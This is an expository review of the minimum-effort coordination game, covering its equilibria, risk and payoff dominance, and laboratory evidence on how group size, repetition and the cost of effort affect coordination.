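# Minimum-effort coordination games and evolutionary explanations of how people play them

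## The game and its many equilibria

The minimum-effort game, also called the weakest-link game, models joint work in which the result is only as good as the worst contribution. For example, a team might build a pump, with each person making one part. Careful work is tiring, and everyone gets an equal share of what the pump earns. If one seal leaks, the pump runs only as well as that seal allows, and the others' careful work is wasted. They would all be better off if everyone worked carefully, but nobody wants to take care over their own part if someone else's will be faulty.

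Turned into a game, the situation has n players, each of whom chooses an effort level without seeing what the others choose. Player i then receives

payoff of player i = min(e₁, e₂, …, eₙ) − c × eᵢ

where eᵢ is the player's own effort, the first term is the lowest effort in the group (player i included), and c is what a unit of effort costs, as a fraction of what a unit of the group minimum pays each player. Goeree and Holt (2005), in *An experimental study of costly coordination*, use exactly this form, and a change of units brings most other versions into line with it. The cost c lies between 0 and 1. Effort is never free, but a unit of effort that everybody makes always returns more than it costs.

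### Why every common effort is an equilibrium

A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no player can gain by changing alone. It is strict if any player who changes alone does worse. Suppose all n players choose the same effort e, so each earns e − ce, or (1 − c)e, and one of them considers changing their effort by some amount d.

If the player raises effort to e + d, the minimum stays at e because the others still choose e, so the player loses cd, the cost of the extra effort. If the player lowers effort to e − d, the minimum falls by d. The player saves cd in effort costs but loses d in output, a net loss of (1 − c)d.

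Both losses are positive whenever c is between 0 and 1, so every common effort is a strict equilibrium. (At the lowest and highest efforts, a player can move in only one direction, but the argument is the same.) There are no other equilibria in which each player settles on a definite effort, because when efforts differ, somebody is working above the minimum and could save money by reducing their effort to it.

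The equilibria don't depend on the number of players or, between 0 and 1, on the cost of effort, c. They are the same for 2 players as for 200, and for a cost of 0.1 as for 0.9. The cost changes the size of the two losses, but both stay positive throughout this range, so a player's best reply is always to match the lowest effort among the others. Goeree and Holt conclude that any theory in which people adjust toward the best reply to what they saw last time must make the same prediction at every cost in this range. At c = 0, extra effort can do no harm, and above c = 1, the lowest effort is best whatever the others do.

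When everyone chooses effort e, each player earns (1 − c)e, so equilibria with higher effort are better for everybody. The game differs from a prisoner's dilemma or a standard public-good game, where each person gains by holding back even if all the others contribute. Cartwright (2018), in *The Optimal Strategy in the Minimum Effort Game*, stresses that the best outcome for the group is itself an equilibrium in this game, and that the only trouble with high effort is that one low choice is enough to waste it.

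### The game in dollars

The most cited version comes from an experiment that van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*, ran with students for real money. Each subject picked a whole number from 1 to 7 and earned 20 cents times the group minimum, minus 10 cents times the subject's own number, plus a fixed 60 cents to keep anyone from losing money. That gives these payoffs:

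| Own effort | Min. 1 | Min. 2 | Min. 3 | Min. 4 | Min. 5 | Min. 6 | Min. 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.70 | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| 2 | $0.60 | $0.80 | – | – | – | – | – |
| 3 | $0.50 | $0.70 | $0.90 | – | – | – | – |
| 4 | $0.40 | $0.60 | $0.80 | $1.00 | – | – | – |
| 5 | $0.30 | $0.50 | $0.70 | $0.90 | $1.10 | – | – |
| 6 | $0.20 | $0.40 | $0.60 | $0.80 | $1.00 | $1.20 | – |
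| 7 | $0.10 | $0.30 | $0.50 | $0.70 | $0.90 | $1.10 | $1.30 |

The blank cells are impossible, since the group minimum can't be higher than one's own effort. The equilibria run down the diagonal, from $0.70 each when all choose 1 to $1.30 each when all choose 7. A subject who chooses 1 is certain to earn $0.70, while one who chooses 7 earns $0.10 if somebody else chooses 1.

Subtracting the fixed 60 cents from each payoff in the table and dividing by 20 cents gives the notation above, without changing which choice is better. The result is the minimum minus half of one's own effort, so c = 1/2. With this c, a player loses the same amount, 10 cents, by dropping to 6 when everyone else is at 7 as by climbing to 2 when everyone else is at 1.

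### Payoff dominance and risk dominance

With two players and only two effort levels, 1 and 2, the whole game fits in four cells. These are the payoffs to one of the players:

| | Other player chooses 1 | Other player chooses 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Own effort 1 | 1 − c | 1 − c |
| Own effort 2 | 1 − 2c | 2 − 2c |

The game has one equilibrium in which both players choose 1 and another in which both choose 2. The second gives each player twice the payoff, which makes it the payoff-dominant equilibrium, the one that is best for everyone.

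But the high-effort equilibrium may not be the safer one. When both players are at 1, a player who moves up alone loses c. When both are at 2, a player who moves down alone loses 1 − c. The equilibrium with the larger loss from deviating is risk-dominant, as the game theorists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten defined the term. So low effort is risk-dominant when c > 1 − c, that is, when c > 1/2, and high effort is risk-dominant when c < 1/2.

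The same threshold applies to a player who has no idea what the other will do and treats the two choices as equally likely. Effort 2 then yields 3/2 − 2c on average and effort 1 yields 1 − c, so effort 2 is better exactly when c is below 1/2. With c = 1/4, effort 2 yields 1.5 if the other player also chooses it and 0.5 otherwise, for an average of 1, while effort 1 yields a sure 0.75. With c = 3/4, effort 2 yields 0.5 or −0.5, for an average of 0, while effort 1 yields a sure 0.25.

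Unlike the set of equilibria, the risk-dominant choice therefore depends on the cost of effort. But risk dominance applies only to games with two players and two choices, and Goeree and Holt note that theorists have not agreed on how to extend it to more players or a finer scale of effort. Their own proposal uses a potential function, a single function whose slope with respect to each player's effort matches the slope of that player's payoff. The dollar game, with c = 1/2, is exactly at the threshold, so risk dominance doesn't select an equilibrium even when two players choose between neighbouring efforts.

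### Why the usual refinements do not help

When a game has too many equilibria, game theorists usually apply a refinement, an extra test that an equilibrium must pass. The best known is trembling-hand perfection, which assumes that players sometimes choose something they did not intend. An equilibrium passes if the intended choice is still a best reply when such slips are rare enough.

In the minimum-effort game, matching any common effort remains a best response when players slip rarely enough. Suppose everyone intends e, and each player slips with a small probability ε. All the others choose e or higher with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ⁻¹, which goes to 1 as ε shrinks. Once ε is small enough, this probability exceeds c, so going below e doesn't pay. Going above e would pay only if all the others slipped upward together, and the probability of that goes to 0. The same argument applies at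 e = 1 and at e = 7.

Crawford (1991), in *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil's Experimental Results*, points out that this holds for all strict equilibria. A player who leaves a strict equilibrium loses a definite amount, which small enough trembles cannot offset. The same equilibria also pass two more demanding tests, properness (which assumes that mistakes are rarer the more they reduce a player's payoff) and strategic stability. The only theory he finds that selects a single equilibrium is Harsanyi and Selten's general theory, which puts payoff dominance first and so selects effort 7 whatever the size of the group. That prediction was wrong for van Huyck and colleagues' large groups.

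Adding a little uncertainty about other people's payoffs, instead of trembles, does not select an equilibrium in the game that Asheim and Yoo (2007) study in *Coordinating under incomplete information*. In their version, output rises less and less steeply with the minimum effort. Each player privately knows how much the output is worth to them, and these values are drawn independently. The game has a largest and a smallest equilibrium, and the smallest is always zero effort by everybody. As the differences between players shrink towards zero, the range of equilibrium payoffs returns to what it was without uncertainty. The proof relies on independent draws, so it leaves open what happens when players' private information is correlated.

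### Equilibria in which players randomise

Players may also choose at random between efforts, and this adds what are known as mixed equilibria. Cartwright worked out the full set for a game with K effort levels. Besides the K common efforts there are K(K − 1)/2 mixed equilibria, which for the seven-effort game makes 7 plus 21. In each of the 21, all players randomise between the same two efforts, and each of them chooses the higher one with probability

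p = c^(1/(n − 1))

A player will randomise only if indifferent between the two efforts. Choosing the higher effort raises the minimum only if all n − 1 others also choose it, which happens with probability pⁿ⁻¹. For the player to be indifferent, the expected gain must equal the extra cost, so pⁿ⁻¹ = c.

The mixed equilibrium is perverse as a prediction, because it implies that people choose high effort more often when effort costs more and when groups are larger. This happens only because players must be indifferent between the two efforts. When high effort costs more, a player stays indifferent only if the others are more likely to choose it too, so in equilibrium everyone must choose it more often. On average, each player earns only what they would earn if everyone chose the lower effort.

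### Strategic uncertainty

The formula makes much better sense if p describes what a player believes rather than what players do. Suppose someone thinks that each of the others, independently, will choose high effort with some probability. High effort is then worthwhile only if that probability is greater than c^(1/(n − 1)). Cartwright proves a general version of this, in which the test for each step up the scale depends on how likely the others are to fall short of it, and not on how far short they fall. Filling in some numbers shows how quickly the bar rises:

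| Cost c | 2 players | 5 players | 15 players |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 25% | 71% | 91% |
| 1/2 | 50% | 84% | 95% |
| 3/4 | 75% | 93% | 98% |

When c = 1/2, high effort is worthwhile for a player in a pair if they think the other person is more likely than not to choose it too. In a group of 15 with the same cost, a player needs to be 95 percent sure of each of the other fourteen. Higher costs and larger groups both make high effort harder to justify, as common sense would suggest.

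Everyone knows the rules and payoffs, so players are uncertain only about what the others will choose, which economists call strategic uncertainty. Crawford (1997), in *Learning Dynamics, Lock-in, and Equilibrium Selection in Experimental Coordination Games*, argues that this uncertainty is the main difficulty. It is obvious that all players should choose the highest effort, but high effort is a good bet only if a player thinks it likely that all the others find this obvious and trust everyone else to find it obvious too. This becomes more doubtful as the group grows. These beliefs can also be self-fulfilling, since people who expect a large group to fail will choose low effort and so make it fail.

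Equilibrium analysis has no room for any of this, because it starts from players who already expect the right thing of one another.

### From the stag hunt to the slump

Jean-Jacques Rousseau described the idea in 1755, long before the formula, when writing about the origins of society. His hunters can catch a stag only if all of them keep to their posts, but any one of them can go after a hare alone. In Crawford's version, a hunter gets 2 from a successful stag hunt, 0 from a failed one, and 1 from hunting rabbits, however many hunters there are. This is the two-effort game at c = 1/2, with all the payoffs doubled. Crawford also gives the example of a faculty meeting that cannot start until the last member arrives. Everyone would like it to start on time, but nobody wants to wait, so everyone arriving on time is an equilibrium, and so is everyone arriving ten minutes late.

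The game came into modern economics through the study of unemployment. Bryant (1983), in *A Simple Rational Expectations Keynes-type Model*, modelled an economy in which output per head equals the smallest input that anyone supplies. Cooper and John (1988), in *Coordinating Coordination Failures in Keynesian Models*, then showed what his model had in common with several seemingly different ones. In all of them, more activity by some people makes more activity worthwhile for the rest, a property known as strategic complementarity. There can be several equilibria only if, somewhere along the scale, a player's best effort rises at least one for one with everybody else's. In the minimum-effort game it rises exactly one for one. An economy like this can stay at low output even though no wage or price is stuck and nobody has mistaken expectations. Cooper and John call it a coordination failure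 when a general increase in activity would benefit everyone but no one gains by raising their own activity alone. More recently, Schaal and Taschereau-Dumouchel (2025), in *Coordinating business cycles*, build a quantitative model of booms and recessions on this idea.

The analysis so far does little to predict which equilibrium an economy or a work team will reach. The equilibria are the same for every cost between 0 and 1 and every group size, they all pass the same tests, and they are all stable under the usual evolutionary dynamics. Yet in experiments people put in less effort when effort costs more, and large groups tend to fall to the lowest effort level, while pairs often do not. Cost does affect how much a player loses by making a mistake, and group size affects the chance that nobody lowers their effort. The puzzle is why these two factors affect behaviour so much when they do not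 change the equilibria.

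## Experiments on group size and repeated play

Most of the evidence on group size begins with the dollar game, in which students chose among seven efforts at a cost of c = 1/2. Van Huyck and colleagues ran it with undergraduates at Texas A&M University, using a procedure that Crawford describes. Each large group had 14 to 16 students, who played ten rounds together. In each round they chose their efforts without talking to one another, and the experimenters then announced the lowest effort chosen. Students kept their total earnings from all rounds, which could range from $5.74 to $35.30 for a typical two-hour session.

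After these ten rounds, most groups went on to play five rounds in which effort cost nothing and then five more at the original cost. In some sessions the experimenters then split the students into pairs. The students learned about each later stage only when it was about to start.

### The collapse in large groups

In the first round, 31 percent of the students chose 7, 32 percent chose 5, and only 2 percent chose 1. High effort in a group of 15 requires 95 percent confidence in each of the others, and these shares fall far short of that. If 15 people each independently chose 7 with a probability of 31 percent, all of them would choose it about once in 40 million attempts.

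Efforts then fell quickly. By the tenth round, 72 percent of the students were choosing an effort of 1, the most common choice in every session. In the second stage at this cost, students reached 1 even faster.

The minimum fell further than simple copying would imply. Only two percent of the roughly one hundred students, or about two people, chose 1 in the first round, so at least five of the seven groups must have started with a minimum above 1. If everyone had then matched the announced minimum, it would have stayed the same in those groups. But Weber's *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups* reports that the minimum was 1 in all seven groups in every round after the third, so some students must have gone below the lowest number they had seen. Others came down slowly, and after ten rounds more than a quarter were still paying for effort that did not raise the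 minimum.

The students usually learned only the minimum, so they could not tell whether one person or ten had chosen it. This limited feedback doesn't seem to have been the problem, since Crawford reports that it made little difference when the experimenters announced everybody's choices in a few sessions.

### Costless effort, and back again

The five rounds of costless effort tested whether the students had misread the payoff table or didn't care enough about the money to think about it. The experimenters set c to zero and kept everything else the same, so choosing 7 could never lower a student's payoff and might raise it. In the first of these rounds 84 percent chose 7, and by the fifth 96 percent did.

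Students who didn't understand that their own choice could hold down the minimum, or who didn't want a high minimum, would have had no reason to move to 7 together, so neither explanation accounts for the collapse. But costless effort makes the game much easier, because a player no longer has to guess what anyone else will do. These rounds therefore show that the students understood the rules, but not how well they could reason about one another, which players need to do when effort is costly.

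When the experimenters restored the original cost, 84 percent of the students chose 1 within five rounds. Devetag and Ortmann (2006) point out in *When and Why?* that in four of the six sessions with a costless stage, the group had by then established an efficient precedent. The members of those groups knew that everyone could choose 7, because everyone just had, but this knowledge did not keep their choices high. They also remembered the first ten rounds, in which they had played the same game they were now playing again.

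### Partners and strangers

The pairs came last and used the same payoff table as the large groups. All the students in this stage had already been through two collapses, which should have made them pessimistic. Yet among the 14 pairs that stayed together, the number with both players at 7 rose from 1 in the first round to 12 by the seventh, according to *Increasing Cooperation in Prisoner's Dilemmas by Establishing a Precedent of Efficiency* (Camerer and Knez, 2000). Crawford counts individuals instead of pairs and puts the share at the highest effort at 90 percent. This is better evidence against misunderstanding as an explanation for the collapses than the costless rounds are, because the same people played with the same costs and reached the opposite result.

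In other sessions the students played with a different partner each round. They began much as the large groups had, with 37 percent choosing 7, but their efforts then showed no clear trend. So having only two players was enough to prevent the collapse, but efforts climbed to 7 only when the partners stayed together.

Effort did not collapse among re-matched pairs because the best reply in this treatment is the population's median effort, as Crawford observes, and not its minimum. In a pair, choosing a higher effort raises a player's expected payoff if the probability that the partner will choose at least that much is greater than c. For a player about to meet a stranger, that probability is the share of the population choosing at least that much. With c = 1/2, the player should keep raising effort as long as more than half of the others are higher, which leads to the median. One player choosing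 low effort can pull down the minimum of a large group but hardly moves the median. However, the players saw only the minimum of their own pair, which is a noisy guide to the population's median, and this may be why they took so long to settle on an effort level.

Lasting pairs have a further advantage, because one player can try to teach the other to choose a higher number. A player who holds out at 7 against a partner at 1 earns 10 cents instead of 70. If the partner then moves up to 7, each of them earns $1.30 a round instead of $0.70, so a single good round recovers the 60 cents lost. When partners change, a player who has learned to choose 7 is paired with someone else in the next round. In a large group, every other player has to follow. If each would do so with a probability of 80 percent, the attempt succeeds 80 percent of the time in a pair, 64 percent in a group of three and 4 percent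 in a group of 15. Crawford's reading of the data fits this. Students seemed to choose with the aim of influencing others' next choices only in the lasting pairs, and elsewhere they used past rounds mainly to predict those choices.

A stag hunt experiment by Clark and Sefton, which Devetag and Ortmann describe, separates this kind of teaching from the effect of a shared history. In the first round, about 60 percent of the players who knew they would keep their partner made the risky choice, compared with 30 percent of those who expected a new partner each round. No pair had any history yet, so the players who would keep their partner must have been thinking ahead.

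Other well-known stag hunt results are harder to interpret. Cooper, DeJong, Forsythe and Ross found that players who couldn't communicate mostly failed to reach the better equilibrium. They re-matched their pairs and offered 800 points for the safe choice, against 1,000 or nothing for the risky one. A player therefore needs to be 80 percent sure that the other will make the risky choice, which corresponds to c = 0.8 in the minimum-effort game. Changing partners and the high implied cost both worked against high effort, and the experiment doesn't separate their effects.

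### From two players to three, and upwards

Adding one person to a pair makes a large difference. Knez and Camerer (1994), in *Creating Expectational Assets in the Laboratory*, had 20 groups of three play for five rounds. Four groups reached the efficient equilibrium, 5 ended with all three players choosing 1, and the other 11 did neither. When Knez and Camerer merged two groups into a larger one, the result was always worse.

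Weber pooled these groups with those from several other experiments, all with seven effort levels and similar payoffs. The percentages are the shares of groups with each minimum effort in the fifth round.

| Players in group | Number of groups | Minimum 7 | Minimum 2 to 6 | Minimum 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (lasting pairs) | 37 | 86% | 9% | 5% |
| 3 | 27 | 18% | 45% | 37% |
| 6 | 10 | 0% | 20% | 80% |
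| 8 | 5 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 9 | 2 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 14–16 | 7 | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Nearly all of the change happens between two and six players. Beyond that, the minimum is already close to its lowest possible value, so these figures can't show whether groups of 15 coordinate worse than groups of 8. The data for the larger sizes also come from very few groups.

Part of this pattern is arithmetic. A group's minimum is 1 if even one member chooses 1, and a larger group has more members who might. If each person had a 10 percent chance of choosing 1, whatever the group's size, the minimum would be 1 in 19 percent of pairs, 47 percent of groups of six and 79 percent of groups of 15. By the fourth round, the minimum was 1 in four of Weber's five groups of 12, although only 22 percent of the players had chosen 1 and the most common choice was 4.

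Average effort in Weber's five groups then kept falling along with the minimum, and by the last of the 12 rounds both were at or near 1. Arithmetic can't explain this decline. People in a large group see a low minimum early on and lower their own effort to match it, so a chance difference in the first few rounds becomes a real difference in behaviour.

Later experiments also found that smaller groups coordinate better. Devetag and Ortmann list several teams who reran the original game with 6 to 14 players and saw coordination break down in the same way. Di Girolamo (2015) compared groups of three with groups of six over ten rounds, and the groups of three coordinated better.

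There is less agreement about whether people consider group size before they have any experience of it. In the original experiment, first choices hardly depended on it, with 31 percent choosing an effort of 7 in large groups and 37 percent in re-matched pairs. But the students had already played in a large group before they were paired, so their first choices in pairs were not a clean test of what newcomers would do. Van Huyck, Battalio and Rankin later tested groups of five and seven with a much finer scale of 101 efforts, and payoffs depended on either the second-lowest or the fourth-lowest effort. Devetag and Ortmann report that group size and the effort that determined payoffs both affected choices in the first round, though group size had the weaker effect.

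Players may not recognise group size as the cause of their success or failure. Camerer and Knez describe an experiment they ran with Weber and Rottenstreich, in which a randomly chosen leader urged the group to pick high numbers. Groups of eight to ten failed anyway, and pairs succeeded with or without the speech. Yet players blamed the leaders of the large groups and credited the leaders of the pairs.

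In the plain game, with equal shares and no communication, coordination almost always collapses in large groups. Devetag and Ortmann conclude from their survey that coordination failure is likely to be the exception, both in the laboratory and outside it, but they have in mind all the changes to the game that help, such as letting players communicate. Baranski, Lozano and Nikiforakis (2025) have since added another in *Coordination through Bargaining in Weakest-link Games*, letting group members bargain over how to share what they produce.

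### Whether more rounds help

Ten rounds might be too few for a group to reach the efficient equilibrium. A group stuck at a low minimum loses little by experimenting with higher effort if it has eighty rounds left to benefit. Berninghaus and Ehrhart reported in 1998 that longer play did help. Among their groups of eight, 1 in 6 reached the efficient equilibrium when the game lasted 10 rounds, 3 in 6 with 30 rounds and 5 in 6 with 90. They kept total earnings roughly constant, though, so a longer game also meant less money at stake in each round.

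Gärtner, Östling and Tebbe (2023), in *Do we all coordinate in the long run?*, separately varied the number of rounds (10 or 50) and the stakes (low or five times as high) for 312 people in Copenhagen, who played in 78 groups of four. The cost of effort was c = 2/3 throughout. Average effort began at about 5 and declined in all four conditions. Three of the 38 groups that played 10 rounds reached the efficient equilibrium, as did 4 of the 40 that played 50. The stakes made no difference to how well the groups coordinated either.

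Play in the two experiments started out alike and then diverged because the players reacted differently to earlier rounds. In the older experiment, players who had chosen the group's minimum effort raised their effort in the next round between 48 and 68 percent of the time, depending on the length of the game. In the Copenhagen experiment, such players did so only 8 to 24 percent of the time, and those who had been above the minimum usually lowered their effort.

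Gärtner and colleagues used smaller groups than Berninghaus and Ehrhart, which should have made coordination easier, but a higher effort cost, which should have made it harder. Berninghaus and Ehrhart also repeated a player's last choice automatically if time ran out, and they allowed less time per round in the longer games. However, they had only six groups in each condition, while Gärtner and colleagues calculate that their own sample would have had a better than 94 percent chance of detecting even the smaller of the two effects that Berninghaus and Ehrhart reported. It seems safer to assume that extra rounds alone do not improve a group's coordination.

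In Copenhagen, effort jumped when the experimenters formed new groups, and also when they merely announced another ten rounds for the same group, but it was falling again within a few rounds. Players who only reacted to the last minimum would have had no reason to raise their effort, at least while they stayed in the same group.

Gärtner and colleagues gave their subjects a short test of whether they would reject a tempting wrong answer and work out the right one. Those who scored well tended to start with higher efforts, and groups with higher average scores ended with higher minimums. In *Leading to Efficient Coordination*, Feri, Gantner and colleagues (2022) asked players in each round what minimum they expected from the rest of their group, and many regularly chose more than that. In a single round this only lowers their expected payoff, so wrong guesses about other people can't be the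 only reason that some players stay above the minimum.

### When the median counts instead

Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1991), in *Strategic Uncertainty, Equilibrium Selection, and Coordination Failure in Average Opinion Games*, had groups of nine students play a game in which one low choice can't spoil the result, because payoffs depend on the group's median instead of its minimum. In the main version, each student earned 10 cents times the median, minus 5 cents times the square of the distance between the median and their own number, plus a fixed amount. As in the minimum-effort game, every common effort is a strict equilibrium, and the best one is everyone choosing 7.

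The behaviour was completely different. Crawford reports that, with three minor exceptions, the groups converged within five or ten rounds, always on the median of their own first round. A group that started with a median of 5 ended with everybody choosing 5. In the main version, only 15 percent of first choices were 7, and none of the six groups reached the efficient equilibrium. But the groups' choices didn't slide downwards either. If eight people choose 5 and the ninth chooses 1, the median is still 5, and only the ninth person loses by it.

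Devetag and Ortmann object that this comparison changes the penalty for missing the target as well as the target itself. In the minimum game, the penalty grows in proportion to the distance from the target, and the worst possible outcome is still a gain of 10 cents. In the median game, it grows with the square of the distance, and a student who chooses 7 when the median is 1 loses $1.10. The harsher penalty could explain why people stayed close to the first median.

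That may be part of the explanation, but two other results suggest it isn't all of it. In another version of the median game, van Huyck and colleagues paid nothing to anyone who missed the median. First choices were much higher, with 52 percent at 7, but the groups still ended at the median of their first round. Because that version also penalized mistakes heavily, it doesn't fully answer the objection. The re-matched pairs come closer to answering it. Their efforts didn't collapse, even though they had the same payoffs as the minimum game, including its mild penalties. The only difference was that a player's best reply depended on the population's median.

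### What a theory has to explain

Explaining all these results together is fairly demanding for a theory of the minimum-effort game. The theory must also explain the results of experiments that vary the cost of effort.

- First choices are scattered, and mostly in the middle or upper part of the scale, although everyone faces the same payoffs.
- Groups of six or more almost always fall to a minimum of 1 or close to it, often below the minimum they started with. Large groups do so even when they have just succeeded together at no cost.
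- Pairs that stay together usually climb to the highest effort, but pairs that change partners show no clear trend in either direction.
- Groups of three end up all over the scale. A theory that names one outcome for each cost and group size will therefore be wrong about many of them.
- The starting point decides the result when the median counts, and has no lasting effect when the minimum counts in a large group.
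- A restart raises effort for a few rounds, while a longer game seems to make little difference.
- Some players keep choosing more than the lowest effort they expect from the others.

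## Experiments that change the cost of effort

Experiments on group size mix two effects. A larger group gives each player more people to worry about, and it also makes a low minimum more likely by chance alone. Changing the cost of effort, c, doesn't alter this chance effect, and as long as c stays between 0 and 1, it doesn't alter the equilibria or best replies either. But a change in c does affect how much a player loses by guessing too high or too low. If people choose differently when c changes, the size of those losses must matter to them in some way.

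### One round at each cost

The simplest test is to let people play once at each cost. Goeree and Holt, in *Ten Little Treasures of Game Theory and Ten Intuitive Contradictions*, reported such a test in 2001, using 50 students from economics classes at the University of Virginia. Each student chose a whole number from 110 to 170 and earned, in cents, the lower number in the pair minus c times their own. The cost was 0.1 in one game and 0.9 in the other. These are the payoffs for the two extreme choices:

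| Own effort | c = 0.1, partner at 110 | c = 0.1, partner at 170 | c = 0.9, partner at 110 | c = 0.9, partner at 170 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 110 | 99 | 99 | 11 | 11 |
| 170 | 93 | 153 | −43 | 17 |

A student who chooses 170 instead of 110 risks 6 cents for a chance to gain 54 when the cost of effort is low, but risks 54 cents for a chance to gain 6 when it is high.

The students responded strongly to this difference. At c = 0.1 their choices clustered at 170, and at c = 0.9 the most common choice was 110. Kovach and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *The Focal Quantal Response Equilibrium*, put that last share at about half. The students had not played this game before, so they can't have learned the difference by playing it. They did have some experience with other games, because each session opened with ten rounds of a different two-person game and they played more one-shot games between the two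 costs.

Kovach and Tserenjigmid explain the result by suggesting that people favour choices they could not end up regretting very much. At c = 0.1, the most a student can regret about choosing 170 is 6 cents, against 54 cents for choosing 110. But maximising expected payoff can lead to much the same choices. In a pair, raising effort increases a student's expected payoff as long as the probability that the partner's effort is higher exceeds c. For a student who thinks the partner equally likely to choose anything from 110 to 170, the best effort is then 170 − 60c, or 164 at the low cost and 116 at the high one. A student who wants to minimise the largest possible regret should choose the same numbers. The choices in this game therefore can't show whether students were trying to limit regret or maximise expected payoff.

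### Ten rounds with changing partners

In their 2005 paper, Goeree and Holt studied how play changes over time. They ran six sessions with ten students each, three at c = 1/4 and three at c = 3/4. In each of ten rounds, they paired the students at random without using computers. After each round, students learned only their own earnings and their partner's choice. Students again chose efforts from 110 to 170, but could now choose fractions. The experimenters used this range to avoid numbers that stand out, such as 50 or 100, and gave no numerical examples in the instructions for the same reason. They also avoided c = 1/2, where neither higher nor lower effort is safer.

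In the first round, the cost of effort made no detectable difference. Average efforts in all six sessions started near the middle of the range, and choices in both treatments were statistically indistinguishable from numbers drawn uniformly at random between 110 and 170. Efforts then rose at the low cost and fell at the high cost, and the two sets of sessions had clearly separated by the fifth round. In the last three rounds, every choice at the low cost was above the midpoint of 140, and nearly every choice at the high cost was below it.

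| Average effort, rounds 8–10 | First session | Second session | Third session | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c = 1/4 | 151 | 166 | 159 | 159 |
| c = 3/4 | 131 | 112 | 135 | 126 |

Oddly, students responded to cost at once in the one-shot game but not in the repeated game. The more extreme costs in the one-shot game, 0.1 and 0.9, may be part of the reason. However, when Goeree and Holt later compared c = 1/10 with c = 1/2 in groups of three, effort again began at about the same level under both costs. Experience seems a likelier explanation, because the students in the one-shot game had already spent a good part of the session thinking about how other people would play, while none of those in the repeated game had ever taken part in a coordination experiment.

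People who meet a series of strangers also have a reason to respond to cost even if they only want the best reply to what others are doing. Among re-matched pairs, the best reply is the effort that a fraction c of the others exceed, so it is the median at c = 1/2, higher at c = 1/4 and lower at c = 3/4. If first-round choices are spread evenly, the best replies are 155 at c = 1/4 and 125 at c = 3/4, close to the final averages of 159 and 126. The students could not see the whole population and had to judge it from one partner at a time.

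Goeree and Holt ran two more sessions of 20 rounds each to check whether efforts would keep moving until they reached 170 or 110. Average efforts levelled off after six or seven rounds and moved no closer to the limits, ending up most like the two least extreme of the ten-round sessions. The longer sessions used computers, unlike the first six, so the procedure differed slightly. The results still suggest that the averages in the table would not have kept moving towards the limits with more rounds, at least within the time a laboratory session allows.

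The direction of the effect is hard to doubt, but the evidence for its size is thin. Randomly matched students influence each other, so there are only six independent observations, three sessions at each cost. If cost had no effect, the three low-cost sessions would still have the three highest averages one time in twenty. Cost alone also doesn't determine where a group ends up, since sessions with the same cost differed a good deal. The high-cost averages ranged from 112 to 135, a wider gap than the 16 between the highest of them and the lowest low-cost average. The session that ended at 112 had started lower than the other two high-cost sessions, and Goeree and Holt suppose that this made its members more pessimistic.

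The design also cannot show whether students put in less effort at the higher c because effort was riskier or because there was less to gain from it. More sessions would not help, because raising c always changes both. It increases the loss from choosing more effort than one's partner, and it reduces the gain from raising effort together, since two players who each add a unit gain only 1 − c apiece. Two partners at 160 each earn $1.20 per round when c = 1/4 and 40 cents when c = 3/4.

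### Groups of three

In a group of three, a player needs confidence in each of the others equal to the square root of c, which is 32 percent at c = 1/10 and 71 percent at c = 1/2. Goeree and Holt ran one session at each of these costs, with twelve students re-matched into new groups of three every round. Average effort began between 140 and 150 in both sessions. At c = 1/10 it rose to the upper limit and stayed there after the seventh round. At c = 1/2 it fell, ending close to the 129 that a model fitted to the two-player data had predicted.

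The low-cost session shows that re-matched groups larger than a pair can rise to the highest effort level. Knez and Camerer had found that coordination was much worse with three players than with two, but they had tested only c = 1/2. One session per cost is weak evidence, but the result is consistent with the arithmetic, in which a low enough cost offsets the effect of an extra player.

A further four sessions used the group's median effort, the middle of the three players' choices. Each player earned the median minus c times their own effort. Because players paid for all of their own effort, rather than for their distance from the median as in the median game of van Huyck and colleagues, they had a reason to free-ride. If all three choose 150, one of them can drop to 110 and save the cost of 40 units while the median stays at 150. So no common effort above the minimum is an equilibrium.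 In the equilibria without randomising, two players choose the same effort and the third chooses the minimum, but players who change groups every round have no way to agree on who that will be.

Average effort in the last three rounds was 157 at c = 0.1, 136 and 138 in the two sessions at c = 0.4, and 113 at c = 0.6. An ordering this clear would occur by chance about one time in twelve. The averages at c = 0.4 don't reflect typical behavior, because about two thirds of the final choices in those sessions (35 out of 54) were within 10 units of either end of the scale, as one would expect if some people were working and others free-riding.

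In van Huyck and colleagues' median game, the first round determined the outcome. In the newer game, efforts began at roughly the same level and then diverged according to the cost of effort, so starting points do not always determine the outcome when payoffs depend on the median. This doesn't show whether the harsh penalty in the older game caused its stability, because the newer game both removed the penalty and introduced free-riding.

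### Whether expensive effort speeds things up

An experiment with only two costs can't show whether the effect is gradual or sudden. *Comparative Statics of the Minimum-Effort Coordination Game* (Myung and Romero, 2013) compared five costs, from 0.05 to 0.99, using 60 students at the University of California, Los Angeles. The students played in fixed groups of four for 15 rounds, choosing efforts from 1 to 7 and learning only the group's minimum. They then moved to a new group, usually with a different cost, and did this five times in all, which gave 15 groups for each cost. Payoffs were 1,000 francs (the experiment's own currency) for each unit of the minimum, plus a fixed 5,950 per round.

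| Cost c | Average effort, last 5 rounds | Players making a best reply, first 5 rounds | Players making a best reply, last 5 rounds | Average payoff, first 5 rounds | Average payoff, all 15 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 4.9 | 46% | 86% | 9,148 | 9,791 |
| 0.5 | 4.5 | 48% | 87% | 6,732 | 7,489 |
| 0.9 | 1.2 | 69% | 94% | 5,159 | 5,653 |
| 0.95 | 1.3 | 69% | 96% | 5,031 | 5,560 |
| 0.99 | 1.1 | 75% | 98% | 5,261 | 5,650 |

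Nearly all the change in effort occurs between costs of 0.5 and 0.9. The difference in effort between costs of 0.05 and 0.5 is small enough to be due to chance, although it is larger among students who had already played in two groups. At the three highest costs, almost everyone ended at an effort of 1.

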